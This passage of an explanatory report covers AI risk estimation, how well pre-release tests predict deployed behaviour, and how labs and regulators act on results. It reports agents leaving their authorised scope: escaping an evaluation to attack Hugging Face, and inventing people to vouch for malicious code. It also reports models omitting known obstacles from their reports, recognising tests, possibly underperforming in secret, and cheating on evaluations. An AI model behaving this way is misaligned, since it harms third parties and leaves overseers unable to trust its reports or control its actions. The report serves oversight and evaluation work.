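- GPT-4 Turbo gives in to such tricks in 0.6% of copyright tests.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements end in a lawsuit.
- A typical court award is $31,591.

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The paper presents this estimate as an illustration, and several of the inputs are rough. The 1% covers tricks on any subject, since no figure exists for copyright alone, and the lawsuit rate is the number of US copyright cases divided by the number of takedown notices.

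The choice of award matters even more. The $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale. The annual liability would be about $150 with the paper's low award of $345, and about $1.3 million with its high award of $2.9 million. An expected loss should use the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise far above the typical award. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected liability is closer to $180,000. A company that set aside $14,000 a year would probably have enough most of the time but far too little after a large judgment.

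Weighting by exposure can also produce an estimate that doesn't fit the reader's decision. In a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of cases in scenarios about suicide attempts. They still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, because they put ChatGPT's share of young users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health agency with time to talk to only one company should probably choose OpenAI, but the factor of 14 wouldn't help a school choose between the two products.

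### Whether the numbers are worth having

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these problems. It compares SaferAI's method with an approach that Jackson and others had developed for cyber risks. Its authors include people behind both, so the comparison isn't independent.

| | SaferAI's method | Jackson's approach |
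|---|---|---|
| Starts from | One attack scenario at a time | The variables that together determine whether a risk crosses a limit |
| Produces | A range for the expected annual loss | The probability that the risk is over the limit, which can trigger a pause or an audit |
| Defences | Absent from the first version | Part of the network |
| Main difficulty | Nine scenarios cover only part of the risk | The network needs many probabilities and can't represent feedback loops |

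The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs can grow quickly as variables are added. If ten yes-or-no variables affect one outcome, there are 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case someone has to supply a probability for each. Attackers and defenders also react to each other, but a standard Bayesian network has no loops to represent this feedback, so modellers would need to extend the network or replace it as conditions change.

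SaferAI's method suits a defender who wants to know which step of an attack to block. Jackson's approach is closer to what a regulator needs when deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field will need several risk models for different decisions. If two risk models give different estimates of a loss but rank safeguards the same way by how much of it they prevent, a decision-maker may need only the ranking.

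One argument for estimating risk numerically is that some rules already use numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer can't tell how likely such an event is from a score on a set of hacking challenges. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

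Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. AI adds $0.2 million a year to the loss by expert A's figures and $2.36 million by expert B's. They would disagree about a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year, and they can see that the main reason is their different estimates of the success rate. Researchers could then test that factor before arguing about the rest. If both experts had called the risk "significant", they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

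The first argument against numerical risk estimates is that the data are inadequate. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Incident records are skewed towards what people choose to report, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped an attacker. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to observe what they would achieve without it, which is the baseline for measuring AI's effect.

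A simple risk model that gives a wide range may be more reliable than a detailed one in which most of the links are guesses. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

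Simulated experts would make the work cheaper, but a language model that estimates how dangerous language models are may share the blind spots of the systems it is judging. A more capable model might even recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Workshop participants wanted more research into the method, and some doubted that policymakers would trust it even if its forecasts were as good as people's.

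The most serious objection is that nobody can check the final estimate. Flood modellers can improve their models by comparing them with real floods. The AI catastrophes that these risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Predictions about less extreme attacks can at least be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses hardly move, someone should review it. They also point to a prediction that security firms might be able to check. In one of their scenarios, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang carries out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. Even that test would be hard to interpret, because AI, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

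Researchers can test a single factor more easily than the total. For example, they could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with the experts' forecast. Murray and colleagues want to register such forecasts before the studies begin. An accurate forecast would support the estimate for that factor but wouldn't show that the total is right. Modellers can also vary each factor to see which ones affect the total, and keep a list of assumptions to revisit whenever a much stronger AI model appears.

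Many workshop participants saw current estimates as lower bounds, because they leave out attacks that nobody modelled. This limits the decisions they can support. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most $100,000 a year to losses from cybercrime. Experts A and B both put the added loss above that, and including more kinds of attack would only raise it. If the limit were $5 million, both estimates would be below it, but the regulator couldn't conclude that the risk was acceptable, because the missing attacks might push the loss over the limit.

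## Do results from before release predict what happens in use?

Pre-release results predict what happens in use only as far as the test resembles the use. They can be good evidence that a system can do something, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will, and weaker still that it never will. The risk models in the previous section start from benchmark scores, so any gap between test and use carries over into their estimates. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said there was still uncertainty about how a new model behaves after release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

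### Different users, tools and safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

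Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the ways the test differed from a real attack. The effects in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Overstates what ordinary customers could do |
| No security team was watching the network | Overstates the danger to organisations that have one |
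| One Windows protection was off, and the newest patches were missing | Overstates |
| A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Overstates |
| No human expert steered the models, and a bigger budget might have helped them | Understates |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |

Since the differences push in both directions, nobody can convert 12 out of 12 into the chance of a break-in at a particular company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice is sound, because a company that had assumed no model could complete the test unaided now knows its assumption is out of date.

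OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without the filters that surround it in the product. The measured failure rates therefore probably overstate how often the product fails in ordinary use, which is safer than understating it. The hospital would understate its own failure rate if it ran its pilot with a pharmacist checking every letter, then relied on those results after removing the check.

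### Different requests

OpenAI takes some of its test conversations from real use but picks ones that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. This kind of selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of 1,000 prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that the older model failed, it scores 0% on them and the newer one scores about 90%, although the two are equally safe. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had low refusal rates on its tests of attempts to trick a model because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models.

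Replaying ordinary requests avoids this problem. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI company's engineers and its customers probably ask for different things. The hospital could get a better test by running the assistant on every record from last month.

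Outside evaluators often have little time to try many kinds of request. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had four working days for a narrowed assessment of Astra. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### A system that has changed since the test

Within a month of releasing Astra, OpenAI was offering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, and had added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. A separate appendix makes sense because a model working unattended as an agent can do things that the same model can't do when answering one question at a time.

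New versions of a model can also change in ways that an overall comparison hides. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also adjusted when the model refuses risky requests, after finding that it had become easier to trick.

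Sometimes a published result changes even though the model hasn't. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. A hospital that downloaded the system card on release day would have had the wrong figures.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test understates how often it misbehaves:

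measured rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Here a is the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If a is 80%, the measured rate is 1%. Running more cases of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

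GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 9% of simulated coding tasks. If those were the only tasks it recognised as tests, the correction would be small, since dividing by 0.91 raises the measured rate by about a tenth. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to clarify that a related measure counts only what the model writes in its reasoning. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

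Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. Transformer also quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not notice if Astra secretly underperformed.

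Evaluators disagree about how much this undermines their work. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested. Yet he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. The two views are compatible because a test can give good evidence against a long-term scheme and still give a poor estimate of how often an agent will take a forbidden shortcut in use.

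### The biology trial

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on the assumption that a model which can troubleshoot like an expert can help a novice do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to that assumption. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

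The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI making novices either much less successful or more than twice as successful.

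The team then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The analysis also deserves less weight than a planned one because the team added it after seeing how few people had finished. The factor of 1.4 can't be compounded across the three core tasks. The same model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

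There were other signs of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Knowledge tests would have suggested a larger effect than the trial found. Models of this generation beat experts on several biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models for their benchmark scores. In a survey connected with the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core sequence, and 12% without. One explanation is that specialists write the benchmark questions in technical language, and that novices, unlike specialists, often can't tell when an answer is wrong. During the trial, the models frequently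 recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with your hands.

The trial is therefore good evidence against inferring uplift (how many more novices would succeed with a model's help) directly from a knowledge score. A developer can still use a high score as a reason for precaution, as OpenAI does.

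The trial doesn't settle the matter for newer models. Even for the models of 2025, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have improved a great deal since, and people are getting better at using them. In the trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing its tasks wouldn't show that someone could carry out a whole project. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. A developer deciding on safeguards today has good reason to doubt that a high score means high uplift, but lacks a measurement showing that uplift is still small.

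### Collecting evidence from many users

A trial like this is expensive and covers one kind of work. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), an attempt based at Virginia State University to collect evidence about people's use of AI more routinely. FRAME is meant to measure what context specification identifies as worth measuring for an organisation.

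Its planned testing sandbox would have thousands of people use commercial AI products remotely for realistic tasks. Software would record whether they used an answer, overrode it or went back to their old way of working, and the participants would describe what happened. Scripted chatbot sessions would go through the same scenarios without human participants. A "metrics hub" would then regularly publish figures such as how much time people spend correcting the AI.

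Running people and scripts through the same scenarios is the most useful part of the plan, because comparing the results would show how much users change the outcome. Schwartz and Waters call the variety in how people phrase requests and use the answers "user entropy", and object that most evaluations treat it as noise. If an assistant answered 95% of scripted questions correctly but people finished only 60% of the same tasks with it, a buyer would know that the problem lay somewhere in how people used the assistant.

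So far, FRAME has produced a design, a shared vocabulary and a coalition of researchers. The sandbox and the hub are still under development, and the paper's main example, about a transport company deciding what to automate, is hypothetical. To show what observation can add, the paper cites a field study by other researchers, in which employees using generative AI ended up with more work instead of free time. Even in a finished sandbox, the people observed would be doing set tasks, with safe substitutes for dangerous ones. That is closer to use than a benchmark is, but a volunteer at home doesn't have the workload and time pressure of someone on a shift.

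### One hazard from incident to decision

In 2026, the hazard of agents acting outside their authorised scope appeared first in real incidents, then in tests built to look for it, and then in a release decision. In July, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another case from the same month. AISI had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, 19 in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

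The software developer Willison found this entirely unsurprising, since AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI agrees that its set-up contributed. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's scope, but agents exceeded their scope in some runs without that mistake too. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often they would do so in a product with its safeguards on.

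Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, OpenAI's launch announcement included this result but left out less favourable ones from independent tests, although the system card includes them.

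In AISI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, again without filters, and counted the runs in which the model completed an attack on software outside its scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

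The two tests would sit in the same cell of a traceability matrix, yet a buyer who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. They offered the models different temptations. AISI's count of completed attacks also mixes willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the other in 15%, they would complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs. A difference in skill may therefore explain part of the gap, though AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unauthorised activities more often.

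Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested, or attack more freely when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

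AISI published these results on 28 September. On the same day, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the bar for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, The Irish Times, 2026). She referred to OpenAI's internal tests and didn't link the decision to AISI's results or to the summer's incidents. An agent in training at OpenAI had also got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model.

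Here a test result did change a decision. But Jain gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's tendency to leave out known obstacles resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI weighed the fault differently this time.

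### When the test itself is the hazard

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to a commentary in SC Media. That is about one in 47,000 runs. AISI's rate was far higher, but its set-up was different and it counted more kinds of actions. Even Anthropic's rate means real victims when a developer runs this many tests. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything, so testers can't rely on complaints to find these cases.

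In Anthropic's cases, a mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. The security firm Irregular later traced the cases its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. When several developers share a test environment, a single fault can affect all of them.

Testers can apply STPA to their own test. Granting internet access is a command that can be unsafe, and the feedback is any signal that an agent has left its scope. At AISI, the unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July, from general network monitoring. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A week before the alert, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it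 had some warning.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Real attackers have the internet, so a safer test may predict less about real attacks. AISI hopes to limit this loss by controlling which connections an agent can make. The hospital's trial needs a simpler precaution, which is to make sure that no test letter reaches a real family doctor.

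### Updating hazards, tests and thresholds

After release, an incident that fits no existing scenario belongs in the traceability matrix as a new hazard. If it fits a hazard whose test the system passed, the test missed something, and testers should recreate the incident as a test case. The same applies to near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. Testers should withhold some versions of each new case from the developer, or the next model may do well only because it has trained on them. AISI found past incidents valuable for designing tests, but cautions that finding failures nobody has seen before is still an unsolved problem.

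Monitoring can also have a decision rule. In the earlier example, the hospital deploys the assistant after a trial of 60 letters with no serious errors, and would stop using it if the probability that it is a high-error assistant rose above 20%. Suppose a pharmacist then checks the first 100 letters in use for patients with a late change of dose. The middle column assumes that the trial results predict results in use perfectly, and the last column ignores the trial.

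| Serious errors in 100 letters | Probability of a high-error assistant, counting the trial | Probability, ignoring the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 83% |

A hospital should stop at three errors if it fully trusts its trial, and at two if it doesn't trust it at all. Two is safer, because the doctors probably read more carefully during the trial than they do now. If monitoring shows that an error does more harm than expected, the hospital should lower the 20% limit.

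Some changes should make an old result lapse until someone has checked whether it still holds.

| Change | What lapses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Results about its behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra became easier to trick |
| New tools or more independence | Results from tests without them | Always-on agents that run on Astra |
| Weaker safeguard | The estimate of residual risk | The pharmacist stops checking letters |
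| New users or tasks | Any claim that the result covers them | A children's ward adopts the assistant |
| Fault in the test | Every result from that set-up | The HealthBench correction |
| Signs that the model recognises the test | Reassurance from low rates of misbehaviour | Apollo's view of its Astra results |
| Attackers get better models | Estimates of how hard an attack is | The NCSC advises treating cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated |

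Using such a table requires knowing what was tested. The SC Media commentary recommends recording, for every run, the date, the version of the test environment, its internet access and the safeguards in place. If a fault turns up six months later, the evaluator can then say which customers' results it affects.

A lapsed result doesn't always mean repeating the whole test. When the vendor updates the discharge assistant, the hospital could run 30 old records through it in an afternoon and compare the doses with the final charts. That would catch a version that copies more old doses. It wouldn't show whether doctors had stopped checking the letters because the new version writes so smoothly, so the pharmacist should keep sampling signed letters.

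## What makes decision-makers act on the results?

Even if a pharmacist finds three wrong doses in the first hundred letters, the assistant stays in use until somebody with the authority to do so switches it off. A hospital under pressure can ignore its decision rule, reinterpret it or rewrite it. How easily it can do so depends largely on what people agreed before the test and who would notice if they broke the agreement.

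### What to settle before testing

Before the trial, the hospital has to name a decision-maker. It should also name someone who can stop the assistant without that person's consent, because a director who championed the purchase will be slow to reverse it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, shows how a developer has answered the same questions. The hospital's answers are hypothetical.

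| To settle | Hospital | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The medical director | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
| Who else can stop a release | The chief pharmacist can suspend the assistant for a week | The board and a separate trust must approve, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose |
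| Which result triggers which action | Any serious error in 60 letters means rejection | No fixed results; a Risk Report has to explain why the benefits justify the risks |
| How exceptions are recorded | A signed note with the reason, the extra safeguards and an end date | The next Risk Report, due every three to six months, lists noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one |

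In ordinary cases, Anthropic's board and trust receive the decision only after the two executives have made it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary of these reports every quarter.

Recording exceptions also shows which rules people find hard to keep. In 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but readers of such a list should check whether the organisation changed its practice to meet the rule or relaxed the rule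 instead.

The hospital should keep the records, grading instructions and threshold with the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats all of them as evidence for auditors and incident investigations, because the results determine whether an organisation deploys a system, extends its use or withdraws it.

### A report that supports a decision

Suppose the trial ends with one serious error in 60 letters. The report to the medical director could fit on a page:

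| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor signs a letter with an outdated dose, and the patient takes a dangerous amount at home |
| Result | 1 serious error in 60 letters for patients with a late change of dose, or 1.7%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 7.7% |
| Decision rule | Deploy only if there are no serious errors |
| Not tested | Doses that change after the doctor signs, drugs with similar names, and whether doctors still check after a year |

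The director also needs to know what risk remains under each option, including rejection:

| Option | Serious errors per 1,000 such letters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the assistant | 20 | Audit of letters that doctors wrote themselves |
| Deploy it as tested | 17, but possibly up to 77 | Trial |
| Deploy it with a pharmacist checking every letter | 3, but possibly up to 15 | Trial, assuming that the pharmacist catches 80% of errors |
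| Let it draft only the narrative | None seen, but possibly up to 49 | Trial, in which the one error was in the medication list |

The rule still calls for rejection because of the upper figures, even though the assistant did slightly better than the doctors on the best estimates. The pharmacist option looks best, but it relies on an untested assumption. If the director chooses it anyway, she is making an exception, and the signed note should commit her to measuring how many errors the pharmacist catches.

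Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for policymakers that would also help her: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. If the vendor claims that its assistant is as safe as a doctor, that claim is much broader than what a trial on two adult wards tested.

### How firm Anthropic's pledge was

For more than two years, Anthropic had something close to a public decision rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the rule as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the rule included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

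The new policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. Rivals rarely reveal what they are training, so these promises may seldom require a delay. Anthropic can also pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can, and it clarified this in April.

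Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety in the United States had gained little momentum.
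- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for a model "currently not possible".

The policy also includes the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old policy with achievements that include stronger safeguards. But he thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release models based on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He also complains that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they were inconvenient. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic reports that Anthropic employees told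 him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to this.

Anthropic is right that test results can be ambiguous, as they were in the biology trial described earlier. But a decision rule can specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic in practice followed such a rule when it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. So the ambiguity doesn't explain why it dropped the pledge. The argument about competitors does, but a company could use that argument to excuse breaking almost any burdensome promise during a race, when outsiders most need the promise to hold.

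Anthropic says that the need to comply with its old policy led it to develop better software for blocking dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that an advance commitment can work as long as complying is not too burdensome.

Anyone relying on a commitment should also ask who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The hospital could be stricter and forbid any change to the threshold from the first test letter until the decision.

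### Legal duties

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test these systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose. They must use the tests to identify the most appropriate measures for managing risk, and must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Article 9 sets no numbers, so a developer could comply with a lenient threshold if it could defend that threshold as appropriate.

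These duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, which would cover the rail operator's tool for ranking applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the discharge assistant is high-risk would depend partly on whether it counts as a medical device.

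For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a full decision rule. Developers that sign it commit to modelling and evaluating the gravest risks, writing down criteria for accepting them, and going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But developers write the criteria and make the judgment themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whether residual risk is acceptable depends on factors such as how the developer deploys the model and the broader risk landscape. People can therefore still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable after they see the test results.

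California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires a published framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so they still applied after it dropped the pledge from its voluntary policy.

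Older laws can also matter. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. If courts accept this kind of claim, executives will have a good reason to act on hazards their own staff have documented. They may also be tempted to leave hazards undocumented, which is an argument for laws that require the documentation.

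Public bodies in the United States may not need a new law to demand continuing evaluation of AI systems. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing rules on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already give them that authority.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outsiders can notice hazards that a company's own staff overlook, and they have less reason to play down bad results. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Tests of the finished model also miss gaps in how a company monitors its own use of unreleased models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but it is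 right about the timing.

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That month, executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR, the signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent outsider assess their safety practices.

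Two of the resulting arrangements, METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* provides the details of METR's work. Most of the details of Apollo's work come from the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

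| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and substantive talks with other staff unless OpenAI knows |
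| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

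Anthropic isn't equally open with everyone. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of its August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

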